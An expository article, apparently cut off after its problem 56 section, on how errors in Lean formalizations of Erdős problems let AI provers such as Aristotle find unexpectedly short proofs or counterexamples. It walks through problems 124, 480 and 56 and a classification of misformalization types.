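# Unexpectedly easy machine proofs as a sign that a formal statement is wrong

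## How a formal statement can differ from the problem it was meant to state

In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write mathematical statements and proofs as code, and the program checks every step of each proof. Since 2025, AI systems known as provers have searched for Lean proofs of problems that mathematicians list as open. Some of those searches found a short, correct proof much sooner than anyone expected, but the problem remained open because the Lean code did not state the problem that people had in mind.

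An unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to reread the formal statement. The strength of this reason depends on what errors a statement can contain and which of them make it easier to prove or disprove.

### What Lean checks

Here is an unsolved problem in Lean. It comes from the introduction to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of such problems, on the page Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* in Lean's package index:

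```
theorem foo : Transcendental ℚ (rexp 1 + π) := by
  sorry
```

`foo` is just a name. The formal statement, between the colon and `:=`, is that e + π is transcendental, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients has it as a root. Many theorems also have hypotheses, which go in brackets before the colon. For example, `(n : ℕ) (hn : 7 ≤ n)` introduces a natural number n and the assumption that n is at least 7.

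The proof goes after `by`. Nobody has one for the statement about e + π, so the file has `sorry` instead. Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder and notes that Lean gives a warning wherever a proof uses it. The placeholder relies on a special axiom, `sorryAx`, from which Lean will accept any claim, true or false. A file full of these placeholders shows only that Lean recognises every symbol in the statements and that every object is of the right type.

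To solve the problem, a person or a prover replaces `sorry` with a proof. The kernel, a small and trusted part of Lean, then accepts or rejects the proof, regardless of how it was produced. A separate command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals any `sorry` left in the supporting material.

When the kernel accepts a proof, this guarantees only that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and from the definitions in the file and its imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only the first. The strictest check on that page uses Comparator, a tool that can run a proof through several independently written kernels and confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement. Someone still has to write that copy correctly. *Faults in Our Formal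 Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the kernel a trust boundary because the translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean happens before the kernel checks the proof.

A formal statement of an open problem is more likely to differ from the intended one than a formal statement of a known theorem, because there is no known proof to check it against. Someone who formalizes a known proof will usually get stuck if the statement lacks a hypothesis, and will go back and add it.

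### Where the statements come from

Many of the problems that provers have attempted were posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who asked thousands of questions in papers and letters before his death in 1996. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website, Erdős Problems. Some were ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The site added a discussion forum in August 2025. A year later the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

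Formal Conjectures adds one more translation, into Lean. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities run this open-source repository, and anyone can contribute to it. The project's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are solved problems. The rest are supporting statements, such as small checks on definitions. Erdős's problems account for 3,424 statements, more than any other source.

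A prover may be working on Lean code that someone based on Bloom's wording of a remark in a 1960s paper. The meaning can change when Bloom rewords the remark and again when someone translates his wording into Lean.

### Zero, subtraction and division in Lean

Some of the differences come from Lean's conventions about numbers, which surprise people who read the code as ordinary mathematics. The natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction between them never goes below 0. Division by zero returns 0, and division of natural numbers discards the remainder. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives the examples 8 − 20 = 0, 5 / 0 = 0 and 21 / 5 = 4. On the real numbers, the square root of a negative number is 0.

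A function in Lean has to return some value for every input of its type, so whoever defines division must pick a value for division by zero. One proposed alternative is to add a third truth value, "undefined", for statements that contain such expressions. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2021) objects in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* that this would mean giving up classical logic for little benefit.

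Conventions such as 5 / 0 = 0 change what a formula means, but they don't make Lean inconsistent. Nobody can use that equation to prove that 1 = 2, because the rule for cancelling a divisor requires a proof that the divisor is not zero.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a case in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems in Lean. The exercise is to prove that M, the set of all numbers a² + 1, is a proper subset of N, the set of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on. M contains the same numbers except 1.

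The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout. For b = 1, 2 and 3, the difference b² − 4b should be −3, −4 and −3, but Lean gives 0, which makes the whole expression 5. The smallest element of N is then 5, so N doesn't contain 2, which is in M. The formal statement is therefore false, although it matches the exercise almost symbol for symbol.

### Three levels and six types of error

*Formal Conjectures* calls a formal statement faithful if it captures the intended mathematical statement, and a misformalization if it does not. The paper sorts misformalizations into three levels, according to how much of the error comes from the person writing the Lean code and how much from the source text. It divides the levels further into six types.

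In translation-level errors, the source is accurate and explicit, but the Lean code misstates it. These errors come in three types and account for 252 of the 291 errors that contributors have fixed so far.

- A syntactic error comes from the way Lean reads brackets and other punctuation. Erdős problem 1054 defines a function f and asks whether the ratio f(n)/n has limit superior infinity, in other words whether it exceeds every bound. A closing bracket stood in the wrong place, so that "= ∞" ended up inside the expression. The code now asked whether f(n)/n is itself equal to infinity for infinitely many n. A ratio of two whole numbers never is.
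- A semantic error comes from the way Lean represents numbers and other objects. One definition in the repository describes groups with "polynomial growth". It counts the elements that one can reach in n steps from a finite set of generators, and it required this count to be at most C·nᵈ for every natural number n. At n = 0 the bound is 0 for any positive d, but the count is already 1. Standard examples, such as pairs of integers under addition, failed the definition until contributors restricted it to n > 0.
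- A misrepresentation error is a plain mistranslation, such as a missing hypothesis or a quantifier in the wrong place. Erdős problem 944 asks whether there are graphs with certain colouring properties. The formal version fixed the set of vertices first and then asked for a graph on it, which is hopeless if the set has only one vertex.

The underspecified level, whose only type is the implicit convention, covers sources that are accurate but leave something unstated. For example, Problem 58 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some sum of a member of one and a member of the other must be composite. A number theorist will assume that N is large. The Lean version required a composite sum for every N from 1 upwards. This fails at N = 1, where both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which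 is prime.

Finding the unstated conditions in a source can take several attempts. In Erdős problem 978, the question is whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k−2)-th power of any prime. Attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed extra conditions. One condition excludes polynomials for which the same such power divides every value, since the answer for those is obviously no. The website's wording changed as a result.

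A source-level error is a mistake in the text being formalised. One kind is a reporting error, in which one publication repeats another inexactly. Erdős problem 918 asks for an infinite graph in which every subgraph of a certain size has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give neighbouring points different colours, and ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers. A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal includes the words "at most", but a 1969 paper by Erdős omits them, as did a draft of the formal statement.

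The last type, the mathematical error, is a fault in the problem as the source poses it. The repository has recorded only one, in Erdős problem 728. The problem asks for numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, where a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. The source sets no upper limit on the excess, which makes the question trivial.

Classifying a discrepancy is partly a matter of judgement. The website's version of Erdős problem 128 has "subgraph" where Erdős wrote "induced subgraph", which means a subgraph that keeps every edge of the original graph between its vertices. *Formal Conjectures* counts this as an implicit convention, because the problem is trivial if the subgraph need not be induced, but notes that it could also be classed as a reporting error. The formal statement of this problem also had a misrepresentation error.

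### A worked example: polynomials with odd coefficients

An error in a definition affects every statement that uses it. The repository has a definition called `HasOddCoeffs`, for polynomials with integer coefficients that are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. Its first version was:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In words, for every natural number i, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd.

On paper, 3x² + x + 5 has three coefficients, but in Lean `f.coeff` is a function on all the natural numbers and returns 0 above the polynomial's degree. Mathlib has a theorem for this, which the search tool LeanSearch lists as `coeff_eq_zero_of_degree_lt`. The coefficients of 3x² + x + 5 are therefore 5, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Zero is even, so the polynomial fails the definition at i = 3. Every other polynomial fails too, because a polynomial of degree d has the coefficient 0 at i = d + 1.

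Write H(f) for "f satisfies `HasOddCoeffs`", and let P be any property of polynomials. A claim about all polynomials with odd coefficients has this form:

*for every f, if H(f) then P(f)*

The claim could fail only for an f with H(f) true and P(f) false, and no f makes H(f) true, so the claim holds whatever P is. The proof is very short. Applying H(f) to i = d + 1 gives the false statement that 0 is odd, and P(f) follows from that contradiction. The argument never uses P, so Lean would accept both a proof that every such polynomial has a real root and a proof that none does. With the intended definition both claims are false, because x + 1 has a real root and x² + x + 1 does not.

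A claim that some polynomial with odd coefficients has the property P looks like this:

*there is an f with H(f) and P(f)*

This is false for every P, by the same contradiction. Lean would accept a proof that no polynomial with odd coefficients has a real root, even though x + 1 has the root −1.

The correction is small. Contributors replaced "every i" with "every i up to the degree of f":

```
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
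```

A test lemma, a simple fact proved to check a definition, would have exposed the mistake. Under the first version, nobody could have proved that 3x² + x + 5 has odd coefficients.

### What an error does to the difficulty

Someone looking at a surprisingly short proof will care more about how an error changes the statement's difficulty than about where the error came from. An error can make the statement vacuous, weaker, false, harder, or different but about as hard.

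A vacuous statement, like the claims about all polynomials with odd coefficients, is true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Allowing a variable to be 0 can also make a statement vacuous. Another FormalMath exercise that Ammanamanchi and colleagues list asks for a proof that n divides a_n, given a sequence in which, for every n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The exercise is meant for positive n, but the Lean version allows n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum for n = 0 is 0. The hypothesis then implies 0 = 2⁰ = 1, and the conclusion follows immediately from this contradiction.

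A weakened statement asks for less than the problem does. Erdős problem 274 asks whether a group can be split into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes, with every element in exactly one of them. The first formal version used a ready-made notion of partition from Mathlib, under which the parts only have to generate the group. They do not have to cover it. The cyclic group with six elements then qualifies through its subgroups of two and three elements, which together contain only four of the six. (The same version also fixed the group in advance, which was a separate mistake.)

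Leaving out part of the conclusion typically makes a problem easier, as when a problem asks for an inequality and its cases of equality but the Lean code has only the inequality. Leaving out a hypothesis tends to make it harder, because the theorem then has to hold in cases that the source excluded. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier, but this is right mainly for omissions from the conclusion.

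If the statement fails in one of those cases, it is false. A single example may refute it, as N = 1 does in Green's problem, but someone has to look for a refutation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 flawed statements, all unprovable, and ran two provers that searched only for proofs. Neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The failures on the flawed versions looked no different from failures on hard problems.

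A formal statement becomes harder to prove if it includes extra cases that are true but difficult. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott proved this for all odd numbers above 5 only in 2013. Someone who forgot "sufficiently large" and formalized Vinogradov's theorem for all odd numbers above 5 would have to prove Helfgott's result instead.

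Sometimes a formal statement covers extra cases but is about as hard to prove as the original. An exercise in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook is to show that, for any linear map on a finite-dimensional space V, some subspace shares only the zero vector with the map's null space and has the same image under the map as V. The Lean version in ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, is unfaithful because it leaves out "finite-dimensional". The theorem is still true without this hypothesis, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it is needed. Lean includes the axiom of choice, which guarantees that every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space has both required properties.

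An error in a formal statement can allow an easy proof or refutation only if it makes the statement vacuous, weaker or false. Even then, a weakened problem may still be difficult, and the first counterexample to a false statement may be very large. If the error makes the statement harder, a prover will probably fail, as it would on most open problems. If the statement is different but about as hard, a proof will be about as long as people expected.

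An audit in *Formal Conjectures* gives a rough idea of how common each kind of error is. It covered 100 statements from the repository, none of them open problems, and found 14 unfaithful, which the paper treats as a minimum. Four were unprovable as written. Three were weaker than the source, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. The other seven were slightly different problems, at least as hard as the originals, and an easy proof would not have revealed the error in any of them.

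## Erdős problem 124: a short proof of a restated conjecture

The Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 contained a small mistake. Erdős had made a more important change on paper in 1997, when he restated a conjecture that he and three other mathematicians had published the year before. The restatement is much easier to prove than the original, but nobody noticed this until a prover solved it in November 2025.

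The mathematician Boris Alexeev selected some open problems and left Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, working on them overnight. Aristotle had already reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It returned a complete Lean proof of problem 124. Vlad Tenev, one of Harmonic's founders, announced the proof as the solution to the conjecture in the 1996 paper.

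The news reached the Lean community's chat server on 30 November in Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). About three hours later, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, confirmed there that the proof was correct. Bloom added that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem, and that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one.

### The conjecture of 1996 and the question of 1997

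The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Adding different powers of 3 gives numbers such as 10 (9 + 1) and 12 (9 + 3), but never 2 or 5. The possible sums are exactly the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1.

If we can also add different powers of 4 and different powers of 7, we can reach many more numbers. For example, 5 is 4 + 1, and 6 is 3 + 1 + 1 + 1, with one 1 from each base. Problem 124 is about which sets of bases are enough to reach every sufficiently large integer in this way.

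The question goes back to an older theorem about products. If a and b have no common factor, every sufficiently large integer is a sum of different numbers of the form aˢ·bᵗ. This stays true if one forbids all exponents below some minimum, however high the minimum is. Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996), in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, asked the same question about pure powers. Their conjecture, as Melfi restates it in *On certain positive integer sequences*, allows any minimum exponent k from 1 upwards:

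- **1996.** Let D be a finite set of integers greater than 1, and let k be at least 1. Using only the powers dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹, dᵏ⁺² and so on of each d in D, one can reach every sufficiently large integer if and only if (i) the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 and (ii) no integer greater than 1 divides every member of D.

In 1997 Erdős, now writing alone, put a similar question into two collections of problems. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of documentation for Formal Conjectures, gives it in this form:

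- **1997.** Let D be a finite set of integers, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Using the powers 1, d, d² and so on of each d in D, can one reach every sufficiently large integer?

Both versions include the condition on the fractions, which the bases 3, 4 and 7 only just meet because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The 1996 paper credits Carl Pomerance with observing that the condition is necessary. Suppose the fractions add up to c, where c is below 1. Powers of all the bases nearly coincide at arbitrarily large numbers. If x is such a number, the powers of d below x add up to roughly x/(d − 1), so the smaller powers of all the bases add up to about c·x. The allowed sums therefore miss the integers between that total and x.

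The 1997 version omits condition (ii), on common divisors, which the 1996 version needs. For example, the fractions for the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 add up to about 1.05, but if every exponent is at least 1, every available power is a multiple of 3, and so is every sum.

The 1997 version also allows the exponent 0, and d⁰ is 1 for every base. These 1s make the question easy. They also mean that a common divisor of the bases no longer rules out the integers it doesn't divide, so omitting condition (ii) is consistent with the rest of the 1997 question.

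### Brown's criterion and the short proof

A user of the Erdős Problems forum, tsaf, wrote out a short version of the proof in ordinary language. The main tool is Brown's criterion, which J. L. Brown published in 1961. It applies to a list of positive integers in increasing order, possibly with repeats, that starts with 1. Every positive integer is a sum of entries from the list, each used at most once, if and only if:

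*each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it.*

To see why, suppose the entries so far add up to S and one can reach every number from 0 to S with them. With a new entry x, one can also reach every number from x to x + S. If x is at most S + 1, the two ranges leave no gap, so one can reach every number from 0 to x + S. If x is larger than S + 1, one cannot reach S + 1, even with later entries, because they are all at least as large as x.

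For the 1997 question, the list consists of all the powers of all the bases, in order. With the bases 3, 4 and 7 it begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. There are three 1s because each base supplies its own. The proof then checks Brown's condition for an arbitrary entry x greater than 1:

1. Take one base d, and let dᵐ be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d are 1, d, d² and so on up to dᵐ⁻¹. By the formula for a geometric series, they add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1).
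2. Since dᵐ is at least x, this sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Add up these bounds for all the bases. The entries before x come to at least x − 1 times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1).
4. The fractions add up to at least 1, so the entries before x come to at least x − 1. In other words, x is at most 1 more than their sum, as Brown's criterion requires.

That is the whole proof. In the example, the entries before 49 add up to 69, and the criterion needs only 48.

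The argument shows that every positive integer can be written as a sum of the allowed powers, although Erdős asked only about sufficiently large integers. The restriction to sufficiently large integers is necessary in the 1996 version, where 1 cannot be written this way because the exponents must be at least 1, but it is unnecessary in the 1997 version. A qualification that a proof never needs may be left over from a different problem, as this one was.

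### Why the proof does not reach the 1996 conjecture

With the same three bases and a minimum exponent of 1, the list becomes 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Brown's criterion fails at the first entry, which would have to be 1.

The problem extends beyond the start of the list. The entries 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and 49 all satisfy the inequality in Brown's criterion, but 16 numbers below 49 are unreachable, from 1 and 2 up to 45 and 48. Adding an entry copies the existing pattern of reachable numbers, including its gaps, further along the number line. The induction behind Brown's criterion has to start from an unbroken run of reachable numbers, and for the 1996 version someone has to find a long enough run by other means.

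The inequality is also no longer guaranteed. If the smallest power of d in the list is dᵏ, the powers of d below x add up to (dᵐ − dᵏ)/(d − 1), which is less than before. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the same calculation guarantees only that the entries before x add up to at least x − 4 when k = 1, and at least x − 3,264 when k = 5. The conjecture covers every k, so this shortfall has no upper limit.

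If the fractions add up to more than 1, this shortfall stops mattering once x is large enough, and only the problem of the starting run remains. If they add up to exactly 1, the shortfall remains in the calculation however large x is. The true sum is usually well above the guaranteed minimum, except where the next power of every base lies just above x. A proof along these lines would need to bound how close powers of different integers can be to each other, which the proof of the 1997 version does not do.

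Particular cases are tractable. Google DeepMind's page credits the 1996 paper's four authors with a result for the bases 3, 4 and 7.

Bloom came to a similar view of the difference on the problem's forum page, writing that the real difficulty of the 1996 conjecture may lie in removing 1, together with the condition on common divisors that this makes necessary.

### The changed source and the mistake in Lean

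The Erdős Problems website had used the 1997 wording, and the Lean statement followed the website. Comparing the Lean code with the website would not have revealed the change, because both had the easy version. Finding it required checking the 1996 paper.

The mathematician Terence Tao described the case on Mastodon. He had been listing kinds of open problems that automated tools could now solve with little effort, and added those that, "due to a technical flaw in their description, are unexpectedly easy to resolve". By Tao's account, Erdős stated problem 124 in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them. The omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and nobody noticed this until Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem.

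Tao's description needs some care, because leaving out a hypothesis usually makes a theorem harder or false. Removing condition (ii) broadened the claim to cover sets such as 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. The problem became easy because of a different change, which lowered the minimum exponent for powers used in a sum. This weakens the conclusion, since it is easier to prove that one can reach every large integer when more powers are available.

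The mistake in the Lean code was separate. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement at first included an unintended extra hypothesis. If the proof had relied on it, Aristotle would have solved only part of the 1997 question.

The mistake was harmless because the proof did not use the extra hypothesis. A Lean proof that never refers to a hypothesis remains valid, with at most small changes to the code, when someone deletes that hypothesis from the statement. The same short proof therefore worked for the corrected statement, so the mistake, though real, did not explain why the proof was short.

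It is less clear whether the 1997 version is an error. Bloom thought Erdős might have known the easy argument, meant to repeat the harder 1996 conjecture, and written it down wrongly. Bloom called this pure speculation and pointed to some weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, as its four authors probably would have if they had known it. So Erdős may have asked the 1997 question deliberately, without seeing how easy it was.

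How one should describe Aristotle's result depends on whether Erdős miswrote the conjecture. If he did, the Lean statement formalizes a question he never meant to ask. If he meant what he wrote, the statement correctly formalizes his question, which was easy, and the only real error was the extra hypothesis.

Even the 1996 paper's statement of the conjecture does not explicitly require the set of bases to be finite. In 2004 Giuseppe Melfi showed that the conjecture is false for infinite sets, because some infinite sets of bases reach every sufficiently large integer even though their fractions have an arbitrarily small sum. Melfi's construction uses as bases p + 1 and all the numbers n²·p, where p is a large prime.

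- The k-th powers of the numbers n²·p are pᵏ times the 2k-th powers of all positive integers. By a known theorem, every sufficiently large integer is a sum of different 2k-th powers. The bases n²·p therefore reach every sufficiently large multiple of pᵏ.
- Infinitely many powers of p + 1 leave the remainder 1 on division by pᵏ. Adding the right number of them gives any remainder, and the multiples of pᵏ do the rest.

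Ronald Graham, who co-wrote the 1996 paper, told Melfi that he and his co-authors had meant only finite sets. Melfi found this gap in the wording by ordinary mathematical work, two decades before anyone ran a prover on the problem. The corrected Lean file uses finite sets and includes a version of Melfi's result.

### How mathematicians read a short proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, was among the first to reply in Nguyễn's thread. Before anyone got excited, he wanted someone who knew the problem, such as Bloom, to confirm that the statement was right. He had not read it carefully but thought there was some issue with the Lean version. It also had to be checked whether the literature already contained a solution, as it had for other problems on the website.

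A few minutes later Buzzard remarked that the solution was very short, and that most interesting problems in mathematics are unlikely to have very short solutions. Buzzard cited a theorem of logic that, for every number B, some provable statement has no proof shorter than B times the statement's length. If every provable statement had a proof within that length, a program could decide whether a given statement is provable by mechanically checking every possible proof up to that length. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for a system that includes ordinary arithmetic.

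The logician James Hanson objected to this step. The statements the theorem supplies are artificial, and Hanson suspected that Buzzard would call them artificial in any other discussion. No theorem shows that mathematically interesting results can be arbitrarily hard to prove. For instance, nobody can rule out an elementary three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson also mentioned the board game Go, where strong computer programs changed how people open a game because human players had long missed better strategies.

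Hanson did not think problem 124 was an example of this, and wrote that it was "pretty reasonable to guess that the statement was just written down wrong". The two agreed that a very short proof was suspicious here but disagreed about why.

Hanson was right about the logic. The theorem shows that some statements have only long proofs, but it gives no information about the particular statements mathematicians choose to study. Experience better supports Buzzard's expectation. When many capable people have worked on a problem, they have usually tried the short arguments, so a new one is surprising. This support depends on how hard people have tried.

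Timothy Chow, another mathematician in the thread, questioned the link between a proof's length and its difficulty. Mathematicians found the famously long proof of the classification of finite simple groups, while many open conjectures presumably have much shorter proofs that nobody has discovered. On this view, a short proof can still be hard to find, so its length alone is a poor guide to whether the problem was serious.

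Bloom's first reaction, on the website's forum, shows how a formal proof moves suspicion away from the proof itself. Bloom would have expected the four experts who wrote the 1996 paper to see an argument this simple, and would normally have suspected an overlooked subtlety in the proof. But Bloom couldn't find one, and Lean had accepted the proof, so it had to be correct. The remaining explanations were that the experts had missed something easy or that the problem was not quite the one they had worked on.

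Bloom then judged the solved version in Nguyễn's thread to be very easy, about as hard as a math competition problem. Bloom wouldn't have been surprised if a competition had already used it, in which case the solution might have been in Aristotle's training data. Nobody in the thread identified such a problem.

Bloom also objected to the idea that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve the problem for 30 years. Erdős had asked the easy version in two fairly obscure collections, and probably no one had thought about it seriously. Bloom had copied it onto the website and moved on. The site is meant to include every problem Erdős posed, important or not. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had hoped from the start that modern methods would solve many of the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems.

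All this weakens the case for treating the short proof as evidence of an error. A proof of a few lines is less surprising for a problem that hardly anyone has looked at than for one that experts have tried hard to solve, and the statement may be exactly what its author intended. Two days later the thread was discussing Aristotle's solution of problem 481, which was also easy but had been stated correctly.

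Alexeev defended the result on the grounds that the proof was beautiful and Erdős really had listed the problem as open, but did not defend the larger claim that others had made for it. Alexeev said that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem, with an olympiad-style proof, but not "the" version.

Joseph Myers, a contributor to the same thread, thought the episode showed how little the word "unsolved" conveys. An unsolved problem may have a forgotten solution in an old paper. It may follow almost at once from a known result, or the people who thought about it may not have known the result they needed. Perhaps nobody spent much time on it. Its literal wording may also be much easier to prove or disprove than its author intended, in which case someone can reword it to keep the idea and block the easy argument. Problem 124 fits several of these descriptions, since the 1997 version follows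 from Brown's criterion, hardly anyone had worked on it, and its wording may not be what Erdős meant.

### What happened to the 1996 conjecture

Bloom proposed to keep listing problem 124 as open on the website. He would add the condition on common divisors to the main statement and note in a remark that Aristotle had solved the easier version, which Erdős had also posed. Alexeev agreed that the 1996 conjecture was still open and found the plan reasonable, but suggested separate, linked entries for the two versions as an alternative.

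The maintainers of Formal Conjectures wrote two separate Lean theorems. The first sets the minimum exponent k to 0 and has no condition on common divisors. The second requires k to be nonzero and the greatest common divisor of the bases to be 1. Because the theorems are separate, a proof of the first can no longer be mistaken for a proof of the second.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's page credited Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the k = 0 version. It gave the other version as a conjecture of Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, with no proof listed.

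## Erdős problems 480, 56 and 918: proofs and counterexamples that used an error in the statement

The mistake in the Lean version of problem 124 did not affect the proof, but for problems 480, 56 and 918, provers found short arguments that depend on an error in the statement. In problem 480, the error is in the Lean code. Problem 56 lacked a condition that mathematicians had taken for granted since the 1960s, and the wording of problem 918 had changed in print long before anyone wrote it in Lean.

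### Problem 480: a condition on the wrong variable

Mathematicians have asked how close together some terms of an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 must come. For points on a circle of circumference 1, two of the first n must lie within 1/n of each other, because there is no room to space them all farther apart. The main question is how far the constant 1 in this bound can be lowered. Chung and Graham (2016) cite a theorem of de Bruijn and Erdős that lowers it to about 0.72 for infinitely many n.

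Problem 480, a conjecture of the mathematician Donald Newman, compares terms that are n places apart. primereboot's *Problem #480*, a copy of the Erdős Problems entry from January 2026, gives it in this form:

*inf over n of lim inf over m of n·|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/√5 ≈ 0.447*

For a fixed n, consecutive values are found by multiplying n by the difference between each term and the term n places later. The lim inf is the smallest number that these values approach infinitely often. Newman conjectured that a good choice of n brings the lim inf down to 0.447, or as close to it as one likes. Fan Chung and Ronald Graham proved the conjecture in 1984 with a smaller constant, about 0.394, and showed that this constant was the best possible. A faithful Lean proof would therefore have formalized a known theorem.

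The Lean version asks for infinitely many pairs (m, n). On Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 480*, as the page stood in January 2026, a pair counts if it satisfies:

*m ≠ 0 and |x(m + n) − x(n)| ≤ 1/(√5·n)*

The denominator contains n, so the code should exclude n = 0, but it excludes m = 0. It also subtracts x(n), whereas Newman's conjecture subtracts x(m).

If the code subtracted x(m), the case n = 0 would prove the statement for any sequence. The left side would be |x(m) − x(m)|, which is 0. The right side would be 1/(√5·0), which is also 0 because Lean evaluates 1/0 as 0. The condition would then be 0 ≤ 0, which is true for every m, so the infinitely many pairs (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), … would all satisfy it.

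This argument depends on the sign ≤. The same file contains Chung and Graham's sharper theorem, which does subtract x(m) and again excludes only m = 0. But it uses <, so at n = 0 the condition is 0 < 0, which is never true. Leaving out the condition n ≠ 0 therefore changes nothing.

With x(n), as in the main statement on the page, n = 0 no longer settles the matter. The condition becomes x(m) = x(0), which never holds in a sequence without repeated terms. However, the changed subscript allows a different short proof, with no division by zero:

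1. Suppose only finitely many pairs count. Then, from some n onwards, every x(n) is more than 1/(√5·n) away from all later terms.
2. Around each of these x(n), draw an interval of length 1/(√5·n). No two intervals overlap, because half the length of one plus half the length of a later one is less than the distance between their centres.
3. All the intervals fit into a stretch of the number line less than 2 units long.
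4. Their lengths add up to 1/√5 times the sum of 1/n, 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on. This sum is infinite, which contradicts step 3.

The proof works equally well with any other positive constant in place of 1/√5, because the wrong subscript makes the permitted difference between two terms depend on the position of the earlier one. In Newman's conjecture, it depends on how far apart the terms are.

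Accounts differ on whether Aristotle proved or refuted the formal statement of problem 480. The mathematical physicist John Baez, correcting an earlier post about which company had solved which Erdős problems, wrote that Aristotle "found a trivial proof" by exploiting a formalization error. Others have described the result as a counterexample. Baez must be right, because the formal statement is true with either subscript and Lean would not have accepted a refutation. Allowing n = 0 can only add pairs to a set that is supposed to be infinite, which may make the claim easier to prove but cannot make it false.

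### Problem 56: counterexamples at 212 and at 2

Two whole numbers are relatively prime if no prime divides both. Problem 56 is about choosing as many numbers as possible from 1 to N without including k + 1 numbers that are all relatively prime to each other. One way is to take every number divisible by at least one of the first k primes. Among any k + 1 of these numbers, two must be divisible by the same one of those primes. Erdős conjectured, in print by 1962, that no larger set is possible.

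In 1994 Ahlswede and Khachatrian, in *On Extremal Sets Without Coprimes*, found a larger set for k = 212 and every N from 1,752,967 to 1,754,328. Their set and Erdős's both contain all multiples of the first 208 primes. They differ in what comes next:

- Erdős's set includes the multiples of the next four primes, which are 1289, 1291, 1297 and 1301. Most of these are also multiples of a smaller prime, so only 34 of them are new.
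- Ahlswede and Khachatrian take the nine primes from 1289 to 1327 and add every product of two different ones. There are 36 such products.

The larger set still satisfies the condition. At most 208 numbers from the common part can be relatively prime to each other. The products add at most four more, because each is divisible by two of the nine primes and relatively prime products can't share a prime. The total is therefore at most 212, below the forbidden 213.

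The construction needs ten consecutive primes with suitable gaps. Ahlswede and Khachatrian report that, among the primes below 5,000, only the run starting at 1289 works.

Aristotle refuted the Lean version with values around 2. For instance, if N and k are both 2, Erdős's set consists of the multiples of the first two primes, 2 and 3, up to 2, so its only member is 2. The set {1, 2} is larger, but it has only two members, so it can't contain three numbers that are relatively prime to each other.

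The cause is the number 1, which is relatively prime to everything and a multiple of no prime. If N is smaller than the k-th prime, every number from 2 to N is a multiple of one of the first k − 1 primes, so Erdős's set contains everything except 1. Adding 1 does not break the rule, because numbers that are all relatively prime to each other can include at most 1 and one multiple of each of those primes, which makes k numbers. The conjecture therefore fails for every positive N below the k-th prime. When N reaches the k-th prime, adding 1 does break the rule, because 1 and the first k primes are k + 1 numbers that are relatively prime to each other.

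The missing hypothesis is that N is at least the k-th prime. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 56* now includes it, with a comment that it is there to avoid trivial counterexamples. The website's wording, as copied in primereboot's *Problem #56*, opens with the same condition.

Experts had evidently read the conjecture this way all along. Ahlswede and Khachatrian state it for all positive integers n and k (their n is N here) and remark that it is easy to prove for k = 1 and k = 2. Taken literally, that remark is wrong, since the conjecture fails when N = k = 2. Nobody working on the problem would have counted this counterexample as a solution. Otherwise the conjecture would not have stayed open until 1994, and Szabó and Tóth would not have published a proof of the case k = 3 in 1985.

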